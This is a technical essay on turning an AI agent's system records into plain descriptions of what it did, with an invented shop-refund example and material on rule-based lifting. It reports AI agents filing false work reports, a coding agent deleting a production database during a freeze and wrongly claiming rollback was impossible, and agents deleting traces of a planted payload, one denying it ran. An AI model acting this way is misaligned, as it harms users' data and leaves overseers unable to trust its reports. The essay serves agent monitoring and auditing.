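# From System Change Records to Meaningful Task Effects: How an AI Agent's Recorded Changes Are Described

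## From system records to the sentence a user needs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. In the usual design, which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes, the model returns a structured response, and a surrounding program called the runtime extracts the tool calls and their arguments and executes them. The model then receives the results, and the next step begins. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists code, tool interfaces and graphical interfaces as their means of acting. By the end of a task, an agent may have edited files, changed rows in a database and triggered emails to customers.

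The person who delegated a task usually sees only the agent's self-report, a message describing what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers who hand work to coding agents tend to return to this message instead of following each action, and that it often becomes the primary account of what changed. Yet 37.24% of the 435 reports annotated for the paper contained at least one false or unsupported claim. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues that an operating system cannot assume an agent reports its own status truthfully, as it could with a process, because agents can fabricate reports of success.

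Sometimes the state of the system shows that what an agent told the user is wrong. In July 2025, SaaStr's founder reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted his application's production database during a code freeze and then told him that a rollback was impossible. The platform's rollback restored the data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes this incident and two others in which agents deleted production data.

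After a task, there are two places to look for what happened. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates the "world" (database rows, committed values, files on disk) from the history that the agent sees, which may be complete, partial or false after a mistake. Many systems routinely capture changes to the world for replication, auditing or debugging. From here on, "change record" means data captured by a system that shows what someone or something altered, excluding reports the agent writes. There are several kinds of change record, and a person can learn much more from some than from others.

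### What the records contain

The lowest-level kind is the system call trace. A program cannot open a file or send data over a network by itself. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, and each such request is a system call. On Linux, the tool strace runs a command and prints every call it makes, with the call's name, its arguments and its return value. The manual page *strace(1)* gives this example:

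`open("/dev/null", O_RDONLY) = 3`

The program called the kernel to open a file for reading only, and the kernel returned the number 3, which the program will use to refer to that file. A failed call typically returns -1 and an error name.

Most of the detail in such a trace is not what a user needs. In a demonstration from O'Reilly's *Changing the Kernel Is Hard*, printing the word "hello" from a file takes over 100 system calls. By default, strace also prints only the first 32 bytes of any string, so the content is often missing.

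Strace is suited to inspecting a particular program. Engineers more often use eBPF, a Linux technology for running small programs inside the kernel, to watch a whole machine continuously. According to the *eBPF Documentation*, someone with the necessary privileges first loads a program into the kernel. A verifier checks that it will always run to completion and will not access memory out of bounds, and a compiler turns it into machine code. The program is attached to a hook, such as the entry point of a system call, and runs every time execution passes that point. It can store what it finds in a shared data structure called a map, which an ordinary monitoring program reads. If the kernel has no ready-made hook in the right place, a developer can create one, called a kernel probe or kprobe.

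Kernel-level recording is useful for monitoring agents because of its coverage. An agent may write a script during a task, and the script may start further processes. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these processes can be absent from the trace kept by the agent's own framework. Their file operations still go through the kernel, so they can be recorded there.

A database change log is closer to what a shopkeeper or an accountant would recognise. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, keeps a write-ahead log that describes changes at the level of storage. PostgreSQL's *Logical Decoding Concepts* explains that a feature called logical decoding turns this log into a stream of rows or SQL statements, which a reader can interpret without knowing the database's internals. Debezium, which captures changes from several databases, repackages them as one record per changed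 row. Debezium's *Event Record Changes* shows the record's parts, which include a code for the operation, the source of the change, a timestamp, and the row's values before and after. In a worked example in Apache's documentation, the weight of product 111, a "Big 2-wheel scooter", changes from 5.18 to 5.15, and the rest of the row stays the same. Somebody may have corrected a typing error, or the manufacturer may have changed a part, and the record is consistent with both.

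PostgreSQL always supplies the new version of an inserted or updated row, but whether it supplies the old version, the "before" half of such a record, depends on the table's "replica identity" setting, according to PostgreSQL's *Logical Decoding*. By default, AWS notes, the log keeps only the key columns of the old row. The FULL setting keeps every old value but makes log records roughly twice as large for updates. With the default, a person reading the log could find that a customer's store credit is now 0 but could not learn from that record that it used to be 20.

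The common record of changes to documents and source code is the file difference. A program compares two versions of a text file and lists the lines found only in the old version, usually marked with a minus sign, and those found only in the new version, marked with a plus sign. It also includes a few unchanged lines for context. If an agent removed clause 7 from a contract, the difference would show the clause's lines with minus signs, along with every later heading that was renumbered as a result. The program needs only the current file and a copy from before the task, so nobody has to watch the agent work.

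### One refund, seven rows

The following example is invented. A shop uses an agent for customer service, and an employee asks it to refund order 1042, which cost 39.90 euros. The agent works for a few seconds and reports that it has refunded the order. In the shop's database, seven rows have changed:

| Row | Table | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refunds | (no row) | order 1042, amount 39.90, status "pending" |
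| 2 | payments | refunded amount 0.00 | refunded amount 39.90 |
| 3 | orders | status "paid" | status "refunded" |
| 4 | stock | quantity 14 | quantity 15 |
| 5 | audit log | (no row) | new entry for order 1042 |
| 6 | email queue | (no row) | message to the customer, status "queued" |
| 7 | customers | store credit 20.00 | store credit 0.00 |

Lower down, part of the same work might look like this in a system call trace, with the longer strings shortened:

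```
sendto(9, "\27\3\3\1\306"..., 459, MSG_NOSIGNAL, NULL, 0) = 459
recvfrom(10, "Q\0\0\0\233UPDATE payments SET refunde"..., 8192, 0, NULL, NULL) = 156
pwrite64(14, "\26\321\5\0\1\0\0\0"..., 8192, 10616832) = 8192
fdatasync(14) = 0
```

The first line comes from the machine running the agent and shows only 459 encrypted bytes leaving for the shop's server. On the server, the database process receives an SQL statement, writes an 8,192-byte page to its log and forces the page onto the disk. Only the second line contains any business terms, and the 32-byte limit cuts it off in the middle of "refunded", before the amount.

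The sentence the employee wants, "refund issued", is at the top. It describes an effect, which is a change described in the terms of the activity it belongs to. The calls, the rows and the sentence all concern the same few seconds of work, but nobody could work out the sentence from the calls alone, however carefully they read them. The rows are much easier to interpret because their column names are English words, and a person who knew the shop would probably recognise a refund in them.

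But row 7 shows that the customer lost 20 euros of credit, which a reader of "refund issued" would not expect. The shop may withdraw a promotional voucher when a customer returns the purchase that earned it, in which case the change is part of an ordinary refund. Or the agent may have removed the credit by mistake. The recorded values would be the same in either case. Until someone connects row 7 to an effect, it is an unexplained change, meaning a recorded change that no reported effect accounts for.

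The table of seven rows is a net difference, which compares the system's state before and after the task and leaves out the steps in between. An event log lists the individual operations in order, including those the agent later undid. Suppose the agent first entered 93.90 as the refunded amount, noticed the mistake, set the value back to 0 and entered 39.90. An event log would hold three updates to the payment row, while the net difference would hold only the change from 0.00 to 39.90. File differences are also net differences. System call traces and database change logs are event logs, though PostgreSQL's decoded stream omits changes that the database rolled back before they took effect.

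Whether to describe only the final state or also the changes that led to it depends on what the reader wants to know. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark in which agents handle retail returns and other business tasks, scores only the final state of the database, so an agent isn't penalized for a failed call if it recovers. That seems right for deciding whether the job got done, but not for an auditor who wants to know whether the agent had, even briefly, refunded more than the order was worth.

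Net differences can also hide an agent's change when other people use the database. If a second customer buys the same item while the agent is working, the agent's change raises stock by one and the purchase lowers it by one, so row 4 disappears from the comparison even though the agent's change happened. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose system checks what an agent's operation leaves behind, therefore require evidence linking every change the system can observe to the particular execution. They don't let the agent supply that evidence because, they argue, letting it report its own outcome would reduce the check to "self-attestation".

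### The semantic gap, and another gap of the same name

The semantic gap is the difference between what a change record contains and the effect a person wants to know about. Lifting means deriving a description of effects from change records. The term comes from software engineering, where *A Rule-Based Approach to the Semantic Lifting of Model Differences* (Kehrer, Kelter and Taentzer, 2011) addresses the same problem in design diagrams. A tool that compares two versions of a diagram finds low-level changes, which can look very different from the user's editing commands and which people often cannot understand. Lifting can happen in stages. PostgreSQL performs a small lift when it turns storage-level log entries into rows, which is easy because the database holds the definitions of its own tables. Getting from the seven rows to "refund issued" is harder because a database does not normally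 contain a definition of a refund.

Writers on AI agents also use "semantic gap" in a different sense, for the gap between what an agent intends and what it does. (Before either use, Chen and Noble (2001) applied the term to monitoring virtual machines in *When Virtual Is Better Than Real*.) Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, define it as the gap between an agent's high-level intent and its low-level system actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a problem of enforcement: people write a policy at one level of abstraction but have to enforce it at another, where the agent's instructions have already become tool calls. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the example of "investigate the failed deployment", a harmless-sounding request that may lead to file reads, new processes, network connections and the use of credentials.

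The gap between records and effects, the subject here, concerns what an agent's operations amounted to, regardless of what anyone was trying to do. It differs from the gap between intent and action, which concerns whether the operations carry out what the agent was trying to do. In a case from Zhang and colleagues, an agent has approval to change invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid", and it does so. The database, however, contains a trigger, a stored rule that makes a further change whenever a certain kind of update happens, and the trigger inserts a notification that nobody approved. Even perfect knowledge of the agent's intent would not reveal this notification. It would appear in a complete set of change records, but a reader would still need to work out what it meant.

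It helps to leave the agent's intent out of the description at first, because someone who knows the agent set out to make a refund can easily read all seven rows as a refund, including the one that removed the customer's credit.

An engineer who knew the shop's software could do the lifting by hand for one order, but could hardly do it for every task an agent completes in a day. Automatic methods include fixed rules, comparison with a stated expectation, statistical inference and, increasingly, a describing model. This is a language model, run separately from the acting agent, that receives the change records and writes the description. How does each method do the lifting, and what does it need besides the records? Does a describing model make the same errors that agents make in their self-reports?

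## What makes a recorded change a refund or a removed clause

Every method of lifting needs something besides the change records. A description of an effect, such as "refund issued", is true only if some values changed and the change had a certain standing in the shop's dealings with its customer. The change records cover the values. Anything else that bears on the change's standing is context, including the database's schema, the application's rules, the state of other companies' systems and the conventions people follow.

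The argument has four steps:

1. Whether a description of an effect is true depends on the recorded change and on the context.
2. Two situations can have exactly the same change records but different contexts, so that the description is true in one and false in the other.
3. A function gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.
4. So no function that receives only the change records can give the right description in both situations.

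Let R(s) be the change records of a situation s, and E(s) its effects. If R(s₁) = R(s₂) but E(s₁) ≠ E(s₂), then no function g satisfies g(R(s)) = E(s) for both situations. So no fixed rule, statistical classifier, language model or accountant can determine the effects in both situations from the change records alone.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, and one pair of situations is enough to establish it. Stripe, which processes payments for online shops, gives each shop an isolated test environment. According to Stripe's *Testing*, transactions there don't move funds. Whether a request is real or a test depends on the API key, a secret string that the shop's software sends with it. Stripe advises shops to keep live keys in a secrets vault or in environment variables, both of which are outside the database. Suppose the shop runs two copies of its software that differ only in their keys,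 and an employee asks for the same refund in each. Both databases could record the same seven changes, but a customer gets 39.90 euros back in only one case. The system call trace probably wouldn't help either, because the key is sent in encrypted form.

The shop could usefully add a column that records whether a payment was live. That would distinguish this pair, but not others, such as two live refunds of which the customer's bank sends one back. Somebody would also still have to know what the values in the new column mean. If the shop kept adding records until they included the bank's ledger, its own source code and its terms of sale, they might well determine the effect. The reader would still need that context as much as before, but it would now be in the records.

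People who read change records may still usually get them right. If a shop's main database is only ever connected to a live account, anyone who assumes that a refund is live will be right every time. Lifting from the records alone works as long as the context stays the same, but the context can change without leaving any trace in the records.

### Refunds that fail and emails that nobody sends

Row 1 of the shop's seven changes is a new refund with the status "pending". Stripe's *The Refund object* lists five possible statuses, and Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains how a refund moves between them. The last column of the table below gives a description that each status would support.

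| Status | When a refund has it | A description it supports |
|---|---|---|
| `pending` | Stripe is still processing the refund, or the shop's balance is too low to pay for it | The shop has requested a refund |
| `requires_action` | Stripe needs bank details from the customer | The refund is waiting for the customer |
| `succeeded` | Stripe expects the money to reach the customer's bank | The refund should arrive, or has arrived |
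| `failed` | The bank couldn't process the refund, or a time limit ran out | This refund did not reach the customer |
| `canceled` | Somebody stopped the refund before it went through | The shop withdrew the refund |

A pending refund can fail long after the agent has finished. Stripe holds a card refund as pending if the shop's balance is too low, and the refund fails if the balance is still too low after 45 days. A refund can also fail because the customer has closed the account, and the bank can then take up to 30 days to return the money. A net difference computed at the end of the task would not show either failure.

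Even a refund's "succeeded" status is partly a prediction, because the refund can still fail later. Stripe warns that this can happen with live refunds and provides a test card whose refunds appear to succeed, then fail after a few minutes. For payment methods that have no refund mechanism of their own, such as bank transfers, Stripe first asks the customer for account details. If the customer mistypes the account number and the bank returns the money, the refund's status changes from "succeeded" back to "requires_action".

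Saying that the refund was "issued" could mean that the shop requested it, that Stripe sent the money, or that the customer has received it. The employee may care only about the request, while the customer surely cares about receiving the money. Row 1 supports the first meaning, so a careful description would use a verb with that meaning and include a time, as in "requested a refund of 39.90 euros at 14:05, which Stripe had not yet completed".

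What the customer sees can differ again. When a shop refunds a payment soon after taking it, Stripe may process the refund as a reversal. The original charge then disappears from the customer's statement and no separate credit of 39.90 euros appears, even though the customer has the money. With direct debits, the customer may instead receive two credits, totalling 79.80 euros here, if their bank opens a dispute while the shop is issuing the refund.

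The shop's own database may never reflect these changes. Stripe reports changes by sending events to the shop's software, and the shop is responsible for acting on them. Stripe recommends listening at least for the event that announces a new refund. A shop that listened only for that event would receive no event when the refund failed, and its orders table could show "refunded" indefinitely.

Row 6, the queued email to the customer, is a simpler case. Another program has to take the message from the queue and send it. If that program has crashed or the address is wrong, the row will look the same at the end of the task as if everything had worked. *Work Agents* makes the general point that a system's acceptance of a call does not show that the task succeeded. Row 6 is accurately described as "queued an email to the customer", since "notified the customer" would imply a delivery that the row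 does not record.

Effects can also occur without any local record. Stripe sends its own email about a refund if the shop created the charge for a customer in its Stripe account, the customer has a stored email address, and the shop has turned on a setting in Stripe's Dashboard. The customer might therefore receive Stripe's email, which has no row in the shop's database, but not the email that the database records.

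A local recorder can at least mark where an agent acts outside its coverage. *Cordon* (2026), a system for making agents' actions reversible, first applies file changes to a shadow copy, which it can discard. If a tool tries to change something through a channel that Cordon does not support, Cordon either blocks the operation or records that the agent has gone outside its coverage. Anyone reading that record knows to check the other system for changes. Without such a record, an empty set of change records shows only that nothing changed in the places the recorder covers.

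### Changes that an agent later undoes

Agents sometimes clean up after themselves, which can make the final state misleading. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a case where this matters for security in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*. When a Python program imports a standard module, Python may look in the working folder first. If that folder contains a file with the same name, Python loads that file instead of the genuine module. This is called module shadowing, and an attacker can use it to run code on someone else's machine.

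The researchers planted such a file in a folder where an agent had to process some data. The file passed everything on to the genuine module, so the agent's task still worked, but it also ran a harmless payload that wrote a marker file to disk. In half the trials the file replaced a module that programmers commonly import by name, and in the other half one that other libraries tend to load on their own. Each of the 15 models ran three times in each condition, for a total of 90 trials. A monitor outside the agent's environment logged every file created, modified, deleted or renamed.

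The payload ran in 23 of the 45 trials with a directly imported module and 39 of the 45 with an indirectly loaded one. By the end of these 62 trials, the agent had deleted the marker in 6 and overwritten it in 4, but the monitor's log still contained the evidence. In one other trial, there was a file at the marker's path although the payload had never run. The agent had rewritten the planted file, started Python from a different folder and happened to save its own report at that path.

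By these counts, checking only whether a file existed at that path at the end would have given the wrong answer in seven trials. An automatic check of the marker's state differed from the researchers' full audit only once, presumably because it could use earlier states, not just the last one. The agents' final reports were less reliable. In 49 of the 62 cases, the agents did not mention the security issue, and in one report the agent stated that the file had never run when the log showed 19 executions.

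The rates may not carry over to everyday work, since all the agents used the same simple framework without network access, and some may have guessed that they were in a test. But a few such cases are enough to establish that a final state can fail to show an event. Deleting the marker removed a trace of the execution but didn't undo it, and a malicious payload could have copied the customer list in the meantime.

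An event log rules out more possibilities than a net difference does, but it also needs context. In the trial where the agent saved its report at the marker's path, the log would show a file appearing there, just as it would if the payload had run. Yang and colleagues counted an execution only when both the log and the agent's command history confirmed it.

A net difference is enough when the question concerns only the final state and nothing outside the system has reacted to the states in between. The question "Is clause 7 still in the draft?" usually meets both conditions, but questions about refunds often don't. Suppose the agent records a refund for the wrong order, notices the mistake and restores the old values. The net difference is empty, but if the shop's software had already passed the request to Stripe, the money is on its way to the wrong customer and restoring the database won't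 bring it back. Stripe allows shops to cancel some card refunds for a short time, but only through its Dashboard.

Unlike this mistake, the agent's earlier slip of entering 93.90 euros for an order worth 39.90 could not have cost the shop money. If the software had passed that amount on, Stripe would have refused it, because a shop cannot refund more than the original charge. The two mistakes look much alike in the shop's event log, where each appears as one update followed by another that reverses it. To see the difference, a reader needs to know Stripe's rules and when the software contacts Stripe.

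Only an event log can show whether the agent stayed within its authorised scope (the changes the user's request permitted) at every step.

### Several ways to lose a clause

Changes to a contract can still be hard to describe, even though the change records contain the words that people care about. In an invented supply contract, clause 7 reads "If a delivery is Late, the Customer may withhold 5% of the price," and clause 1 defines "Late" as more than 10 days after the agreed date. A user asks what an agent did to clause 7.

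The contract is a DOCX file, the usual format of Microsoft Word. As the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats* explains, the main content of such a file is in WordprocessingML, a form of XML, which labels pieces of text with tags. If the agent deletes the clause while change tracking is on, the file will contain something like this:

```
<w:del w:id="12" w:author="Contract Agent" w:date="2026-12-01T09:30:00Z">
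  <w:r>
    <w:delText>If a delivery is Late, the Customer may
    withhold 5% of the price.</w:delText>
  </w:r>
</w:del>
```

A tracked deletion keeps the deleted words in the document, inside an element that marks them as deleted. docx4java's *Revisions*, part of an online reference for the format, lists only the type of change and an identifier as compulsory. The author and date are optional, and docx4java's *del (Deleted Run Content)* defines the author as an ordinary string of text, so a program can put any name there. This makes tracked changes weaker evidence than a database log. An agent that edits the XML directly also writes the tracked changes, so they are close to a self-report.

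Tracked changes are also lost when someone accepts them. According to Microsoft's *Accepting Revisions in Open XML Word-Processing Documents*, the software must then remove the deleted text and the markers showing where moved text came from. Someone who has only the resulting file can't tell that clause 7 ever existed, so the safest check is to compare the file with a copy from before the task.

The agent may instead have moved the clause. The format marks a move with a container around the old position and a matching one around the new position, and docx4java treats the text as moved when both are in place. But a program can also record the move as a plain deletion and a plain insertion. Someone who looks through the deletions will then conclude that clause 7 is gone, when it may have become clause 12. Moving a clause often makes no legal difference, but it could make a large one if the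 new position is in a schedule that applies only to overseas orders.

Renumbering clauses can change the meaning of a sentence elsewhere in the contract without changing its text. Suppose the agent deletes clause 6 from a Word document that numbers clauses automatically. The stored text of clause 7 stays the same, but its number on the page changes to 6. If a manually typed sentence elsewhere says "clause 7 survives termination", it now applies to the old clause 8.

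A clause can disappear even when no words are deleted. If the agent deletes the invisible mark at the end of clause 6, clauses 6 and 7 merge into one paragraph, and clause 7 is no longer a separate clause. According to docx4java, the words in the merged paragraphs do not automatically count as deleted.

The hardest case for a reader of change records is an edit to clause 1 that turns "10 days" into "10 years". The tracked changes show one word deleted and one inserted, far from clause 7. Clause 7 is intact, but the edit means the customer will practically never be able to use it.

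Smit and Buekens (2023) explain why this kind of edit is generally possible. They imagine a village game in which anyone who throws a burning torch into a lake and puts out the flame becomes a "firecaster", and firecasters get a medal. The village decides that players who get kicked just before they throw should get a medal too. It can either widen the definition of "firecaster" to include them or change the rule about medals, and the same players get medals either way. Smit and Buekens argue that law generally works like this, and that lawmakers decide on practical grounds whether to change a definition or a consequence.

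Records therefore don't correspond one-to-one with effects. A live refund and a test refund can have the same records even though their effects differ. Deleting clause 7 has nearly the same effect as rewriting the definition, but the records are different, so a tool that checked only for changes to clause 7 would miss the rewritten definition.

It helps to distinguish textual changes from legal effects. Anyone can check the claim "The agent removed clause 7 from the file" against an earlier copy. Checking "The customer can no longer withhold 5%" requires reading the rest of the contract and finding out whether the file binds anybody. If both parties signed the contract last year and the agent has edited the customer's own copy, nobody's rights have changed. The same deletion in a draft that both parties then sign would normally remove the right to withhold. Unless someone has supplied the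 legal context, a description should probably report only the change to the text.

### "X counts as Y in context C"

Philosophers have studied a more general form of the step from a row to a refund. In *Language, Social Ontology and Political Power*, Searle distinguishes brute facts, which can exist without human institutions (one stone is larger than another), from institutional facts, which can't (a piece of paper is a 20-dollar bill). Constitutive rules create institutional facts, and they typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain position of the pieces counts as checkmate in chess. *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions* (2021) notes that in software, sending a message can count as a bid in an auction.

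Searle adds that Y has no physical feature that X lacked, because Y is X, represented in a certain way. If he is right, examining the shop's rows more closely will not reveal a refund in them, just as a microscope will not reveal why a banknote is money. Whether a change is a refund is still a matter of fact, and a description of its effect can be wrong. Searle points out that money depends on people's attitudes, but it is an objective fact that a particular piece of paper is a ten-dollar bill.

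Database rows fit Searle's distinction imperfectly, since a row containing the word "refunded" is hardly a brute fact. Some rows describe things that happen elsewhere, while others help create the facts they record. The refunded amount in row 2 describes money that moves through Stripe and the banks, and it may be wrong. The store credit in row 7 exists largely because the shop keeps a record of it, so setting the balance to 0 comes close to removing the credit itself, even if the customer could dispute the removal.

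The same word can describe a status or confer it. Smit and Buekens observe that in the torch game, a spectator who calls a player a firecaster is describing what happened and may be mistaken. When the umpire says the same thing, the player becomes entitled to a medal, even if the flame never went out. The status "refunded" in row 3 may work like the umpire's ruling inside the shop, where the software might refuse to refund the order again. But it only describes the customer's bank account and, like the spectator's remark, may be mistaken.

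In 1996 the logicians Jones and Sergot formalised the idea, writing A ⇒ₛ B for "A counts as B in institution s". Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, explain how this expresses power. If EᵢA means that agent i brings about A, then EᵢA ⇒ₛ EᵢB means that i has the power, within s, to bring about B by bringing about A. The operator Dₛ marks what the institution recognises. According to Sileno, Boer and van Engers, in *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, Jones and Sergot treat a counts-as statement as implying a constraint that operates in the institution, written Dₛ(A → B). So if the institution recognises that A has happened (DₛA), it also recognises B (DₛB).

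The subscript s is useful for the refund because more than one institution is involved. In the shop, inserting row 1 counts as recording a refund for order 1042. At Stripe, a valid request with a live key counts as creating a refund that moves money. The shop's rows are direct evidence that the shop recorded a refund, but only indirect evidence that Stripe created one that moves money. With a test key, the shop's condition still holds but Stripe's does not, so the same seven rows can accompany different effects.

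The arrow also differs from an ordinary "if ... then". In standard logic, whatever implies B also implies "B or C", for any C. Sileno and colleagues quote Jones and Sergot's example of a person whose words count as marrying a couple. It would be bizarre to conclude that those words also count as guaranteeing that either the couple is married or Nixon is impeached.

Counts-as links have exceptions too. Governatori and Rotolo note that raising a hand at an auction may count as a bid, but not if the person is scratching their head. In their version of the logic, a rule can support a conclusion by default, but any applicable rule against that conclusion blocks it unless a stronger rule supporting it also applies. For instance, a new row in the refunds table could count as a refund by default, and a rule about test keys could block that conclusion. They also include a rule that an agent who does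 nothing after the auction has begun makes no offer. Such an omission has a meaning in the auction but may leave no change record.

Sileno and colleagues discuss a refinement by the philosopher Hindriks that separates the conditions for applying an institutional term from the consequences of applying it. Users of agents often want to know the consequences. The employee who asks about a refund may want to know whether the shop still owes the customer anything, and a description could use the word "refund" correctly without answering that.

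The formal work is also relevant to agents that keep their access for too long. Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, separate the power an institution grants to do something from the practical ability to do it. In their example, an owner leaves goods with a broker, who has the power to sell them. If the broker goes bankrupt, the power lapses, but the broker can still hand the goods to a buyer. Similarly, a shop might withdraw an agent's permission to issue refunds but forget to disable its key. The agent could still produce all seven rows. The model detects that the ability has outlasted the power, but it does not determine whether an act without the power has its intended institutional effect, which here means whether the rows would be a refund.

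That answer has to come from the particular institution, as does nearly everything else needed to fill in X, Y and C. Even for the broker, Marino and colleagues had to write a policy with four initial powers and a rule for each of five actions, specifying which powers and duties the action creates or ends. Someone would have to do the same for the shop, and would need to know, among other things, whether the 20 euros in row 7 came from a voucher that a refund cancels.

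## Rules that turn recorded changes into named operations

A lifting rule is an explicit condition on recorded changes. When the changes meet it, a program reports a named effect. For example, someone who knows the shop writes down once what a refund looks like in its tables, and a program applies that rule to every task. Rules take little compute to run and are easy to inspect. Difficulties arise when several rules match the same change, when no rule matches a change, or when a rule matches but the effect it names did not happen.

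### Deriving rules from edit operations

Kehrer and colleagues worked on the diagrams that software engineers draw to plan a program. In a UML class diagram, boxes stand for kinds of things, such as Person or Developer, and lines stand for relations between them. If an engineer adds an arrowhead to one line, a comparison tool lists two removed references and two added ones in the stored diagram. In a second edit, the engineer takes the "name" attribute that Developer and Manager both have and moves it up to Person, their common parent. The tool lists a deleted attribute, a removed reference and an added reference, along with some redundant changes.

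The method gets from this list back to the engineer's two commands in five steps:

1. Someone specifies each edit operation as a transformation rule, which states what the operation needs to find in the diagram, what it deletes, what it creates and what must be absent.
2. A program derives a recognition rule from each of these edit rules. Where the edit rule deletes an element, the recognition rule looks for a recorded deletion, and where the edit rule creates an element, it looks for a recorded addition. Elements that the operation moves or reconnects but keeps must appear in both versions.
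3. A matching algorithm pairs up the elements of the old and new diagrams. Elements without a partner count as deleted or added, and these make up the low-level difference.
4. The program searches the difference for every place where a recognition rule fits. Each match produces a "semantic change set", a group of low-level changes with the name of an operation.
5. The program resolves overlaps, so that each change ends up in one group.

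Step 2 saves most of the work because recognition rules quickly become too complicated to write comfortably by hand, and a short algorithm can derive them directly from the edit rules. Some operations vary in size. For example, an engineer can move an attribute up from two classes or from ten. For these operations, the program applies a core rule once and further rules as often as they fit.

Overlaps arise because small operations can add up to a larger one. The three changes from moving "name" could also mean that the engineer deleted the attribute from Developer and separately moved Manager's copy to Person. Kehrer and colleagues prefer the explanation with the fewest operations because they assume it is closest to how users see the change. If C is the set of low-level changes, the program looks for the smallest number of groups p₁, ..., pₖ that together contain all of C, with no change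 in more than one group. It keeps every group that overlaps with no other and discards small groups that lie inside a larger one. Only partial overlaps would need a real search, and the basic commands of typical diagram editors produced none.

Two operations can also produce the same changes. The program in Kehrer (2015), *Calculation and Propagation of Model Changes Based on User-level Edit Operations*, then selects the more specific rule, judged first by its number of conditions, then by the types it refers to, then by its number of parameters. If the rules still tie, the program picks one at random, unless someone has assigned priorities. Random selection may be tolerable in a diagram viewer, but a user who asked twice what an agent had done and got two different answers would reasonably stop trusting the tool.

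Kehrer and colleagues tested rules for 41 operations on UML class diagrams and 16 on Simulink diagrams, which engineers use to design embedded systems. In ten revisions of a flight-ticketing model, the average difference contained 310 low-level changes, and lifting them into named operations shortened the list by an average factor of 15.7. For a Simulink model of a car's cruise control, the factor was 6.2. In one test, deleting a single class and everything attached to it produced 91 low-level changes.

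The program grouped every change correctly in the UML tests and recognised more than 95% of the groups in each Simulink test. UML elements were easy to pair because they had permanent identifiers, but the program had to pair Simulink elements by similarity and sometimes made mistakes. A few Simulink commands also had hidden side effects, such as creating default values.

These scores are good evidence that the derivation and matching work, but weaker evidence that the rules cover what engineers do in practice. The researchers made some of the test cases by applying operations from a predefined set. For the ticketing model, they worked out by hand which operations must have led from each revision to the next. They had no log of the engineers' actual commands to compare with.

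Because the method uses a net difference, Kehrer and colleagues assume that each operation's effect either survives entirely or disappears entirely. Kehrer's thesis shows what happens when this assumption fails. Suppose an engineer moves "name" from Developer up to Person, and then up to a still more general class, Entity. The program can't recognise either move, because each one requires a link to Person that exists in neither the old nor the new diagram. It reports a single move from Developer to Entity instead.

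Kehrer regards such "transient effects" as mostly harmless, because the reported operations produce the same diagram. That seems right for diagrams, but not for refunds that a payment company has already acted on.

### Accounting for every change exactly once

Choosing the fewest operations is a rule of thumb. Research on RDF, a format for publishing knowledge on the web, offers something stricter. RDF stores facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, so that a low-level difference is a list of added and deleted triples. Papavassiliou, Flouris and colleagues (2009), in *On Detecting High-Level Changes in RDF/S KBs*, define a high-level change c as

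c = ⟨δ₁, δ₂, φ⟩

where δ₁ is the set of triples that must have been added, δ₂ is the set that must have been deleted, and φ is a condition on the two versions. One of their examples comes from a vocabulary for museums. In the old version, the property "participants" applies to things of the class Onset, and in the new version it applies to the class Event. The difference contains one deleted triple and one added triple. If Onset is a subclass of Event in both versions, the program reports "Generalize Domain". This is more informative than the two triples, because a reader can conclude that existing data about participants is still valid.

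Papavassiliou and colleagues designed their set of changes to have two properties:

- **Completeness:** every added or deleted triple belongs to at least one detected high-level change.
- **Unambiguity** (which they call non-ambiguity): no added or deleted triple belongs to more than one detected high-level change.

Together these mean that each triple belongs to exactly one detected change, so there is only one way to divide up the difference. The detection algorithm picks a triple, finds the change it belongs to, removes all the triples in that change, and continues with what is left. It gives the same result whichever triple it starts from, which might not be true if two changes could include the same triple.

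Conditions and precedence keep the operation names unambiguous. "Change Domain" needs the same kinds of added and deleted triples as "Generalize Domain", but it applies only if neither class is a subclass of the other, so the two can never both apply. The deleted triple alone would also fit the basic change "Delete Domain", but the algorithm reports a basic change only if no composite change covers it.

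This reduced 287 low-level changes between two versions of the museum vocabulary to 62 high-level ones, and 7,312 changes between two versions of the Gene Ontology, a large catalogue used by biologists, to 1,891. The program also found omissions and other mistakes in the museum vocabulary's handwritten release notes, and one of the vocabulary's editors confirmed them. So even careful people with no reason to mislead anyone make errors when they describe their own changes.

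The journal article *High-level change detection in RDF(S) KBs* (Papavasileiou, Flouris and colleagues, 2013) also uses the high-level changes to move backwards and forwards between versions. This is possible because the description loses no information, so anyone who has the old version and the list of changes can reconstruct the new version exactly.

Renaming falls outside these guarantees. When the class "Existing" disappears and "Persistent" appears in the same place, a tool can only guess from their similarity whether the class was renamed or was deleted and a new one added. Papavassiliou and colleagues make this guess in a separate step beforehand, which users can turn off. The museum vocabulary puts a permanent identifier in every name, so the guesses there were always right. Databases usually have such identifiers in the form of primary keys. Contracts often don't, so a tool that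 finds clause 7 gone and a similar clause 12 present has to guess whether the agent moved the clause or wrote a new one.

The guarantees also depend on a fixed list of changes that experts designed together. A football database needs "Add Player", which no general list would include. Roussakis, Chrysakis and colleagues (2015), in *A Flexible Framework for Understanding the Dynamics of Evolving RDF Datasets*, therefore use two layers of changes. Simple changes, which are complete and unambiguous, "consume" the triples. Users define complex changes, which consume simple ones. For example, "Add Player" consumes three simple changes, which give the player a name, a team and the type "athlete". Galani, Papastefanatos and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Detecting Complex Changes on RDF(S) Knowledge Bases*, developed a language for writing such definitions.

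Roussakis and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect user-written definitions to be complete or unambiguous. They resolve conflicts by giving each complex change a priority, and they report any simple change that no complex change has consumed. A shop could use the same approach with few changes.

### Four rules for the refund

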